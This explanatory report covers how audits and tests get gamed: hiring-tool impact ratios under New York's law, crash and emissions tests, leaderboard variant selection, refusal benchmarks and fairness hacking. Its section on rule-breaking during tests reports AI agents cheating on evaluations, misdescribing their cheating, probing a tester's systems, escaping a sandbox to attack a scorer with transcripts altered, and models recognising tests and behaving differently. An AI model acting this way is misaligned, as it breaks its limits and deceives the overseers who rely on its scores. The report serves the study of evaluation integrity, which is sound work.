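The choice of comparison group can decide whether a group appears to pass. Suppose a very small group has a selection rate of 0.60, and two large groups have rates of 0.50 and 0.42. If the auditor compares against the small group, the 0.42 group has a ratio of 0.70 and falls below the 0.8 threshold. If the auditor considers the small group's rate unreliable and compares against the 0.50 group instead, the ratio rises to 0.84, which is above the threshold. Using the small group is defensible, and so is setting it aside, because a rate from a handful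 of people is a poor standard for everyone else. Two auditors can therefore report different results from the same decisions, even with a metric this simple.

Missing data on race and sex is a bigger problem. Many applicants don't state them, and 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, more applicants had missing data than complete data. The law lets auditors exclude these applicants if they report how many there were.

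Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could matter. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and another *x* applicants gave no information. If all *x* belong to this group, its true selection rate is between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose that a tool selected 100 of a group's 200 known applicants, and that another 100 applicants in the group are unknown. If the highest group's selection rate is also 0.50, the reported ratio is 1.00. The group's true rate could be anywhere from 0.33, if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, to 0.67, if it selected them all. Its ratio could therefore range from 0.67 to 1.33.

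Among audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. That bound assumes every missing applicant belongs to the same group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge would be odd, so the result doesn't mean that 70% of the groups suffered adverse impact. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, a group that makes up a fifth of known applicants would have 20 of the 100 missing applicants. Even if the tool rejected all 20, the ratio would be 0.91.

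These ranges would be considerably narrower if the published summary also reported how many of the missing applicants the tool selected, which the employer knows even if it doesn't know their race. If the tool had selected 50 of the 100, at most 50 of them could be rejected members of the group. The lowest possible rate would then be 100/250, or 0.40, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.80 instead of 0.67.

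Gerchick and colleagues found claims that went far beyond this evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

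### Why an earlier study looked more favourable

Wright and colleagues found much more reassuring impact ratios. About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the ratios in the reports were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues put the share above 0.8 at 96% of 386 ratios from 13 unique reports.

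Wright and colleagues' figure is a share of ratios, while the 53% in the later study is the share of audits with at least one low ratio. If each ratio had a 4% chance of being below 0.8 and an audit contained 18 independent ratios, the chance that at least one was below 0.8 would be 1 − 0.96^18, or 52%. Ratios in a real audit aren't independent, because they share a comparison group, and the two studies used different samples. But the two figures are compatible, and neither is very useful alone. A regulator that required every ratio to reach 0.8 would fail about half of the audits, and many of those could have only one low ratio, from a small group.

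Published audits may also overrepresent good results. An employer with a bad result can decide that its tool is outside the law's scope, or give the tool less weight so that the law no longer applies. It might also withhold the audit to manage risk, since publishing a low ratio could help someone sue it under federal law. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain why nearly all the published ratios are above 0.8.

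Nobody knows how often this happens. The 373 employers for which no report was found may have broken the law, may not use such a tool, or may have posted their report somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have published one. For the same reason, the published ratios can't be used to estimate how fair hiring tools in New York are in general.

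### When the audit uses the median and the employer doesn't

Some tools only give each applicant a score, and the employer decides what to do with it. For these tools, Local Law 144 replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio then compares scoring rates.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio based on those rates is 1.00. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 from group A and 4 from group B. The selection rates are 16% and 4%, so the impact ratio for the interview decision is 0.25.

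This can happen when two groups have the same average score but one group's scores are more spread out. The next table assumes that both groups' scores follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in group A and 5.7 in group B.

| Employer's cut-off | Group A above it | Group B above it | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84% | 96% | 0.88 |
| 50, the median | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
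| 55 | 31% | 19% | 0.61 |
| 60 | 16% | 4% | 0.25 |

An employer that rejects only the weakest applicants slightly favours group B, and one that selects only the best few strongly favours group A. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1.00 for both.

The median works better if the employer advances about half of its applicants, or if the two groups' scores have nearly the same distribution. It also gives the auditor the same cut-off for every customer of a tool, so results can be pooled. An auditor who knows the employer's own cut-off can avoid the problem by also calculating the ratio at that cut-off. Reporting the ratio at a few cut-offs on either side would help other employers, and at least one of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected already used several.

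Some employers have no cut-off. Raghavan and Kim note that these employers may interview people in order of score until they make an offer, or show the score to a recruiter who considers it along with other information. Neither the median nor any other threshold fits these uses well. An auditor could compare how many people from each group appear near the top of the list, or compare the final decisions, but those also reflect the recruiter's judgment.

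### How the city checks the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". DCWP, the city department responsible, had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

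DCWP has not confirmed these potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they concern audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt have an interest in the subject because they write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits and conducted a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

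The department found the 32 companies through publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, where several of the researchers behind the two studies work. Its sample therefore consisted of employers that had published something, and the department did little to find employers that should have published an audit but hadn't.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of how many employers comply.

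DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to consult the city's technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

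More thorough checks would catch missing dates, auditors who aren't independent and perhaps ratios with the wrong comparison group. They wouldn't change the median metric or stop employers from relying on pooled data, because the city's rules allow both.

### The ratio outside hiring

The four-fifths rule has also spread to decisions that US employment law doesn't cover. Raghavan and Kim report that companies selling predictive software for consumer finance, housing and criminal law enforcement sometimes cite it as a measure of legal compliance, and that some general-purpose fairness toolkits include it. For examples, they refer to a 2022 report by Watkins, McKenna and Chen, *The Four-Fifths Rule is Not Disparate Impact*.

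People who reuse the 0.8 threshold usually leave out the legal procedure that goes with it. In employment law, a low ratio prompts investigators to ask whether the test is related to the job, and they can take sample size and recruitment into account. A toolkit that marks every ratio below 0.8 as unfair skips that inquiry. Marking every ratio above 0.8 as fair is a worse mistake, because the agencies never treated a high ratio as proof of fairness.

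The ratio's role also changes when developers build it into training. A federal investigator uses it to examine the effects a practice has already had, while a developer may instruct the software to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. Raghavan and Kim contrast this with the long-standing practice of industrial psychologists, who weigh such statistics against a test's validity and other job-related considerations. An automated search returns a model that meets the limit, but the developer may not know which alternatives it rejected. The chosen model could, for instance, rely heavily on where people went to school unless the developer thought to rule that out.

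In hiring, the favourable outcome is being selected. For a tool that flags suspected fraud, it is not being flagged, which makes the 0.8 threshold very lenient. Suppose the tool flags 10% of group A and 15% of group B. Then 90% of group A and 85% of group B are not flagged, so the impact ratio is 0.94, even though members of group B are one and a half times as likely to be flagged. If the tool never flags more than 20% of any group, at least 80% of every group is not flagged, so the ratio cannot fall below 0.8. A tool that flagged 19% of one group and nobody in the other would pass with a ratio of 0.81.

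An auditor could compare the flag rates instead, which gives 10/15, or 0.67, in the first case. But when flags are rare, this ratio has the opposite fault: it can make a small difference look large. If a tool flags 2 people in 10,000 from one group and 3 in 10,000 from another, the ratio is again 0.67, although the rates differ by only one person in 10,000. If auditors also report the rates and the number of people in each group, the next user can see which situation applies.

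The ratio remains a reasonable first check when the decision is a clear yes or no, a moderate share of people get the favourable outcome, and the groups are large. Mortgage approvals can meet these conditions. A low ratio there is a good reason to examine the lender's criteria, but a high one doesn't show that the lender treats equally reliable borrowers alike.

Some newer hiring software doesn't make yes-or-no decisions that an auditor can count. Raghavan and Kim mention tools that extract skills from résumés or write free-form text about candidates. Summaries could describe equally qualified men and women in different terms without selecting or rejecting anyone. An auditor could test for this by changing only the name on a résumé and comparing the summaries, which requires a different metric and pass mark.

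## Safety ratings after the test conditions became known

The four-fifths threshold has been public since 1978, so developers can build a hiring tool to meet it. Most safety tests are public too. Manufacturers who know a test's conditions can prepare for it, which often makes their products safer. Knowing the conditions also makes it easier to game the test, which means raising the score without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure.

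The recorded cases differ in how the score rose and in whether anyone meant to deceive.

| How the score rises | Case | What happened to the property | Evidence about intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving only what the test covers | Driver-side crash protection | Improved for drivers, often less for passengers | Ordinary optimisation, which the tester encouraged |
| Behaving differently under test | Volkswagen's diesel cars | Met the limit only during tests | Deception, which the company admitted |
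| Choosing which version to submit | Chatbot leaderboard | Disputed | Deliberate selection, but no proof of deception |
| Learning the test items | Published safety prompts | Unclear | None, and accidents are plausible |
| Refusing more requests | Refusal benchmarks | Fewer dangerous answers, but no better recognition of danger | Refusal rates alone can't show it |
| Finding answers or breaking rules | AI agents under test | No improvement | Often a loophole that the tester left by accident |

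A misleading score can harm the people who rely on it even if nobody intended to mislead them, though intent matters more to a court deciding on a penalty.

### Crash protection on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. This imitates a collision with a tree or pole, and the impact bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs a crash. Thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016 to do better on the test, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

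IIHS engineers crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. "Intrusion" in the table is how far the structure pushed into the cabin.

| SUV | Passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker structure, possibly normal variation |
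| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion, possibly normal variation |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more intrusion, although both sides looked alike |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more intrusion, although both sides looked alike |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and a visibly different structure |
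| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and a visibly different structure |

Four of the seven cars had a much weaker structure on the side that IIHS didn't test. Some asymmetry is natural, because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. But when IIHS ran an older test, which covers 40% of the car's width, on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, both did about as well as on the driver's side. IIHS explains that countries with right-hand-drive cars also use the older test, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide has to strengthen both sides, whereas only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Two cars are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that manufacturers had designed for the side they expected IIHS to hit.

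There is no sign that the automakers deceived anyone. IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker, because many cars carry a driver but no passenger. An IIHS spokesman told Mays (*Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*) that fixing one side first was a "Band-Aid approach" for models whose full redesign was still far off, and that IIHS expected new designs to protect both sides equally.

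IIHS began to rate passenger-side protection in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating there for its top award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that no car in the first group had a poor or marginal structure. Five had inconsistent airbag protection, though many had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed for the new test. FenderBender's *IIHS rates five small SUVs good* (2018) reports that five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating in April 2018, though small SUVs aren't directly comparable with midsize cars. By 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

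The driver-side rating also still matched real-world safety after manufacturers had spent years designing for it. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared driver deaths in frontal crashes across ratings between 2012 and 2020. Drivers of cars rated marginal were 5% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 12% for cars rated good.

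The crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so these figures cover all frontal crashes. The effect is probably larger in the crashes that the test imitates. On the other hand, IIHS was evaluating its own test. The researchers adjusted for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, but cars with good ratings may have been safer in other ways. The difference between good and acceptable is only one percentage point, so the study gives a buyer little reason to insist on the top rating.

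The study left out passengers, so before 2017 a good rating was decent evidence that a car protected its driver but much weaker evidence that it protected the front passenger.

### Cars that detected the emissions test

US regulators measured the nitrogen oxides in a new car's exhaust while the car ran on laboratory rollers at a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised this sequence and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. About 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had this software, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the 2.0-litre models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit and the 3.0-litre models up to nine times.

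Volkswagen has admitted that it cheated on US emissions tests deliberately. In its plea agreement with the Justice Department, it said that supervisors had realised in about 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet the new US limits and attract enough customers. An engineer warned colleagues by email that a version of the software borrowed from Audi was pure "cycle-beating" and couldn't be used in that form. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor decided to go ahead anyway and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017 and had to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

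The agreement also explains why the company didn't leave the controls on. The larger engines would have used more of a urea solution that cleans the exhaust, which would have required a bigger tank, a smaller trunk and more frequent servicing. When parts failed in some of the smaller cars in 2012, engineers suspected that those cars had stayed in test mode on the road and that this had put too much stress on the exhaust system.

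Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same clean result for the Volkswagens on rollers every time, but it wouldn't have shown how much they polluted on the road. The SUVs with reinforcement on only one side did at least protect their drivers in real crashes. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that its checks would now include screening for software that recognizes the test.

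AI models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, even if no engineer programmed them to. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats this as a separate threat from leaked answers, because a model can recognise a test even when none of its answers have leaked.

### Which version goes on the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It measures what visitors like, which isn't safety, but the dispute over it is unusually well documented. Arena turns the votes into scores. On its scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of

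1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their contests, ignoring ties. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of them, and a lead of 11 points means winning just under 52%.

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena. It gave longer and more engaging answers than the version Meta released to the public, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The difference in quality may be smaller than a thirty-place drop suggests, since the scores of neighbouring models often differ only slightly.

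Visitors preferred the first version's answers, so its score was probably accurate, but the score was for a model that customers couldn't get. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena saying that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". Meta had labelled it "experimental", and an executive denied manipulating the results, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*. Yann LeCun later said that Meta used different models for different benchmarks, which casts doubt on that denial. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* adds that LeCun also claimed to have had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

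*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published weeks after Llama 4 was released, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena shortly before the release. Google had tested ten in the first three months of the year. A company could test as many variants as Arena had room for and publish only the score of the one it chose. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena has an interest in defending its scores.

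The two sides disagree about how much a company gains from this practice. Part of the gain is luck. Suppose a company submits *N* identical copies of a model, and each copy's score has a random error with standard deviation *σ*. On average, the best copy's score is too high by about 0.56*σ* for two copies, 1.54*σ* for ten, 2.0*σ* for 27 and 2.25*σ* for 50. Scores in Singh and colleagues' own trial had margins of error of about 21 points, which makes *σ* about 11. With that error, the best of 27 identical copies would look about 22 points better than it is. More votes reduce *σ*, and Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

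Singh and colleagues' simulation gave larger gains, but they describe it inconsistently. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20 variants, although more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. The criticism is fair because the spread determines the result.

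The trial on the real leaderboard is better evidence. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Arena correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, and a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But a company that can publish the higher score still benefits from the luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

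Arena has since changed its rules. As of April 2026, under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of a model that was tested anonymously stays "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after release. A company that gives Arena early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release that same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. But companies may still test several variants privately, and Arena did not adopt the researchers' proposal to publish every variant's score.

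Fresh votes remove the effect of a lucky run, which is unlikely to repeat, but companies still gain an advantage from picking the variant that Arena's visitors like best. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That holds for a buyer whose users resemble Arena's visitors, but a hospital might get a model that is good at pleasing people unlike its own users.

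Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena's data. As they raised the data's share of the training mix from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with prompts like Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard itself. The result still suggests that a developer can improve a model's score for one audience without improving the model much in general.

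### Safety prompts in the training data

Developers train language models on web text, which can include published test questions, so they can easily train a model on a test by accident. They may also deliberately train a model to refuse well-known attacks. This isn't necessarily gaming the test, since real attackers copy published prompts too. A high score on public prompts is then evidence that the model resists known attacks, but little evidence that it resists new ones.

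*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which block harmful requests before a chatbot sees them. It compared their accuracy on public prompts with their accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

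Contamination could explain the drop, but so could differences between the public and new prompts. Many of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as business or research, which may be harder to spot. A smaller share of them were also harmless. Young's diagram of the test set shows 10 harmless prompts among the 145 new ones, compared with 600 among the 1,300 public ones. A filter that let everything through would therefore score 46% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, even if it had never seen any of them before.

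A cleaner experiment changes only the wording of the request. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, in the newsletter aithos, reports one that used a scenario from November 2023 in which a model can trade shares on inside information. The experimenters wrote 200 new versions of the scenario, of various lengths, and gave each one to each model 100 times.

Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. Qwen 3 made it about 31% of the time with the published wording and at similar rates with versions of similar length, but almost never with much shorter or longer ones. Llama 3.3 made it more than 85% of the time with the published wording, but almost never with much shorter versions.

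If exposure during training caused this, it made the models look less safe than they otherwise were, which is the opposite of gaming the test. This could have happened because the original study reported GPT-4 making the trade, so web pages about it may pair the prompt with the wrong behaviour. But aithos only infers the exposure from the models' training dates, and Claude Haiku 3 also did worst near the published wording, although its training data should predate the prompt. The wording may just be unusually good at provoking the trade, since researchers tend to publish prompts that work. These results cover only one scenario and don't establish the cause, but they show that a single published prompt can give a badly wrong estimate of a model's general behaviour.

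### Refusing more requests

Developers can use the refusal strictness that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found to easily raise a model's score on dangerous requests, by making it refuse more requests of every kind. In a hypothetical example, a model gives each request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The developer can lower the threshold or train the model to recognise danger better.

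| | Original model | Lower threshold | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| Average of the two success rates | 90% | 84% | 94% |

Both new versions score 98% on a benchmark that contains only dangerous requests. Paired tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench also include harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, so they measure the second row of the table and show which version has improved.

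Testing a filter only on harmless prompts would be just as misleading, because the filter could look nearly perfect while missing most harmful ones. In Young's study, the LlamaGuard filters let through 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

The version with the lower threshold does give fewer dangerous answers, so its higher score partly reflects a real improvement. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on who uses the model. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests like those in the paired test, and 10 of them are dangerous. The lower threshold prevents 0.8 dangerous answers on average and refuses about 208 more harmless requests, or 260 for each dangerous answer it prevents. Refusing that many harmless requests could be reasonable if the danger is a mass poisoning, but not if it is a rude joke.

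These numbers also can't show the developer's motive. A company may have lowered the threshold to do well on a benchmark or because it was worried about harm. Paired tests have their own weakness, which is that a developer can also train a model on the public harmless prompts.

### Rule-breaking during tests

AI agents, which can run programs and sometimes browse the web, can also raise a score by finding the answer or by satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task.

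The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to break into a simulated system within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates could be higher because the monitoring software may have missed some cases.

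More capable models didn't cheat more often in this sample, and AISI thinks training methods matter a good deal. Asking the models was a poor way to find out whether they had cheated. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In one run, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, and the model tried to get into the institute's own systems from outside. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

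An attempt to cheat changes a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI's staff read the transcripts of its published evaluations and believe that cheating hasn't inflated those results. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched its own records and found that attempts were common but successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. On one set of 498 programming tasks, for example, the worst-affected model passed five by satisfying the grader without a proper solution. These five account for about one percentage point of its score.

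CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* reports a larger effect, a performance drop of about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks. CAISI also argues that a model's intent doesn't affect whether its score is valid. If the tester left a loophole by accident and a model used it in good faith, the score is still wrong. Comparisons become unfair too, because a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that doesn't.

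A model that cheats successfully on a test of dangerous abilities looks more dangerous than it is, so an auditor might restrict it unnecessarily. Cheating on a test of whether it can do useful work safely makes it look better than it is. In both cases the cheating is also evidence about safety, because a model that ignores limits in a test may ignore them in deployment.

Even a thorough investigation may not settle what a model was trying to do. In July 2026, models in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some safety settings for the test. It first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scorer, as Angulo and colleagues recount.

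Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's designers can't promise scores free of this problem, since it depends on what one model did in one run. Whoever publishes a score has to check the transcript of the run that produced it. In the July case the transcripts had been altered, so an evaluator also needs monitoring that the model can't access.

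## Fairness audits manipulated by the audited party

In many fairness audits, the company under audit supplies most of the evidence. It may define the groups, pick the metric, select the records and run the model on the auditor's queries. If it also knows the metric and pass mark in advance, it can raise its score at each of these steps, deliberately or by accident, without treating anyone more fairly.

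| What the company can influence | How the score improves | What helps to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The groups compared | A badly treated group disappears into a larger one | Counts for every original group |
| The metric reported | Only the favourable result gets published | A written choice of metric made before the results |
| The model submitted | One of many models passes by luck | A test on new data |
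| The records supplied | The sample looks fairer than the full data | A sample that the auditor draws |
| The answers given | The auditor sees different decisions from real users | A comparison with real users' decisions |

### Choosing the groups

In this invented example, a hiring tool assesses applicants from three groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
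| A | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 100 | 48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| C | 100 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| B and C merged | 200 | 83 | 0.415 | 0.83 |

If the report merges B and C, the lowest impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.83 and clears the four-fifths threshold, even though the tool selected the same people. Merging never lowers the lowest ratio, because a merged group's rate lies between the rates of its parts. A critic can instead split groups. Splitting never raises the lowest ratio, and very small groups often have low ratios by chance.

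Merging groups can be honest, for instance when one has only six members. New York's hiring law limits merging by prescribing the categories. Where the law doesn't prescribe them, an auditor can publish the counts for each original group so that readers can undo the merger.

Companies and critics can also choose which characteristics to examine. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm with no built-in bias. Some attributes still showed sizeable gaps, which a critic could report while the company reported others. They call this intra-metric fairness hacking and compare it to p-hacking, in which scientists try many analyses and publish the one that looks significant. An analyst who tests 20 independent attributes at the 5% level, none with a real gap, will find at least one "significant" gap 64% of the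 time.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Meding and Hagendorff tried it on a model that predicts how much medical care people use, with survey data containing 134 yes-or-no attributes. The racial gap in true positive rates was 12.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8 before the correction and from −9.3 to 33.4 after it. The corrected interval included zero, so the gap was no longer significant. A gap of 8.4 points in selection rates stayed significant.

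This correction protects companies against false accusations, but it can also help them hide a real gap. Each extra attribute widens the intervals, so a company that wants a statistically insignificant result benefits from a long list of attributes. An interval that reaches 33 points is poor evidence of fairness. When a company claims to be fair, the auditor should require the whole interval to lie within the tolerated gap, so that too little data counts against the claim.

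### Choosing the metric

Inter-metric fairness hacking means trying several metrics and reporting a convenient one. In the medical data, Meding and Hagendorff calculated 12 metrics for race. Eight indicated bias against Black people and four indicated bias against white people. Some of these differences may be noise, but more data wouldn't remove the problem, since the metrics measure different things. In a simulation where the algorithm was far less accurate for one group, three metrics, including the gap in selection rates, still showed no significant bias.

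Meding and Hagendorff call the dispute over COMPAS arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but they say nobody can assert that either side did it intentionally. The problem for an auditor is that a company can choose a definition of fairness after seeing which one its tool satisfies.

One answer is to publish more results. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes a multiverse analysis, which reports the scores from many combinations of design choices together, so readers can see whether a favourable score is typical. Meding and Hagendorff are more cautious about listing every fairness metric, because the list will contain contradictions. They would report only justified metrics, or explain why some of the listed results don't count.

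### Searching for a model that passes

A company can also keep the groups and metric fixed and train models until one passes. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking, whether or not the company means to mislead anyone. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

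| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one division |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression was the least fair on average by a wide margin, but a company that reported only the division in the last column could present it as the fairest. The favourable result also may not hold in another location. In another experiment, a logistic regression model had a gap of 8.7 points in the Boston county where Black and colleagues trained it and 30.6 points in a more rural part of the region.

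Regulators can't simply ban companies from searching for models with better fairness scores. Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law should require companies to look for models that do the same job with less discrimination. Requiring this search is compatible with preventing audit manipulation if the company searches on one dataset and reports the score from another not used in the search. The company should also report how many models it tried.

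### Selecting the records

An auditor who receives a sample from the company has to trust that it resembles the full data. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tested how much a dishonest company could gain from this trust. They took 5,000 records from one dataset and 20,000 from each of six others, and trained a model for each dataset. They then built samples that had better impact ratios but stayed as close as possible to the original data.

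In this setup, a supervisory authority can compare the sample with the full dataset using seven statistical tests, each at the 95% confidence level. The last two columns show the highest impact ratio a sample reached while passing all seven, for samples of 10% and 20% of the records.

| Dataset | True ratio | 10% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, an older income dataset | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
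| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No gain |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The manipulated samples reached the 0.8 threshold undetected on three of the seven datasets, two of which had true ratios close to it. In the fraud data, only about 1% of cases are positive, so a sample of 2,000 contains about 20 positive cases, and a few records can change the ratio a great deal.

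Small samples are easy to manipulate because the changes can fall within normal chance variation. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67. In a sample with rates of 28% and 22.5%, the ratio is 0.80. With 100 men and 100 women, the two sets of rates differ by only two or three people in each group, and chance alone typically moves each count by four or five. With 10,000 of each, they differ by 200 men and 250 women, while chance typically moves each count by only 40 to 46.

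No single test caught every manipulation. Samples designed to be close to the original data in Wasserstein distance often failed tests based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. On three datasets, the Kullback–Leibler tests rejected every sample from the methods that altered people's records. Lafargue and colleagues therefore recommend combining tests and requiring large samples. Their results apply to an audited party that knows the tests and can draw many samples before submitting one.

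They also advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample freely. An authority with the full dataset can recalculate the ratio and can still use the tests as evidence that the company submitted a misleading sample.

### Giving the auditor different answers

Some auditors send their own questions to a company's model. The company can then answer them differently from the way it treats real users. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how little this takes when the auditor measures the gap in selection rates:

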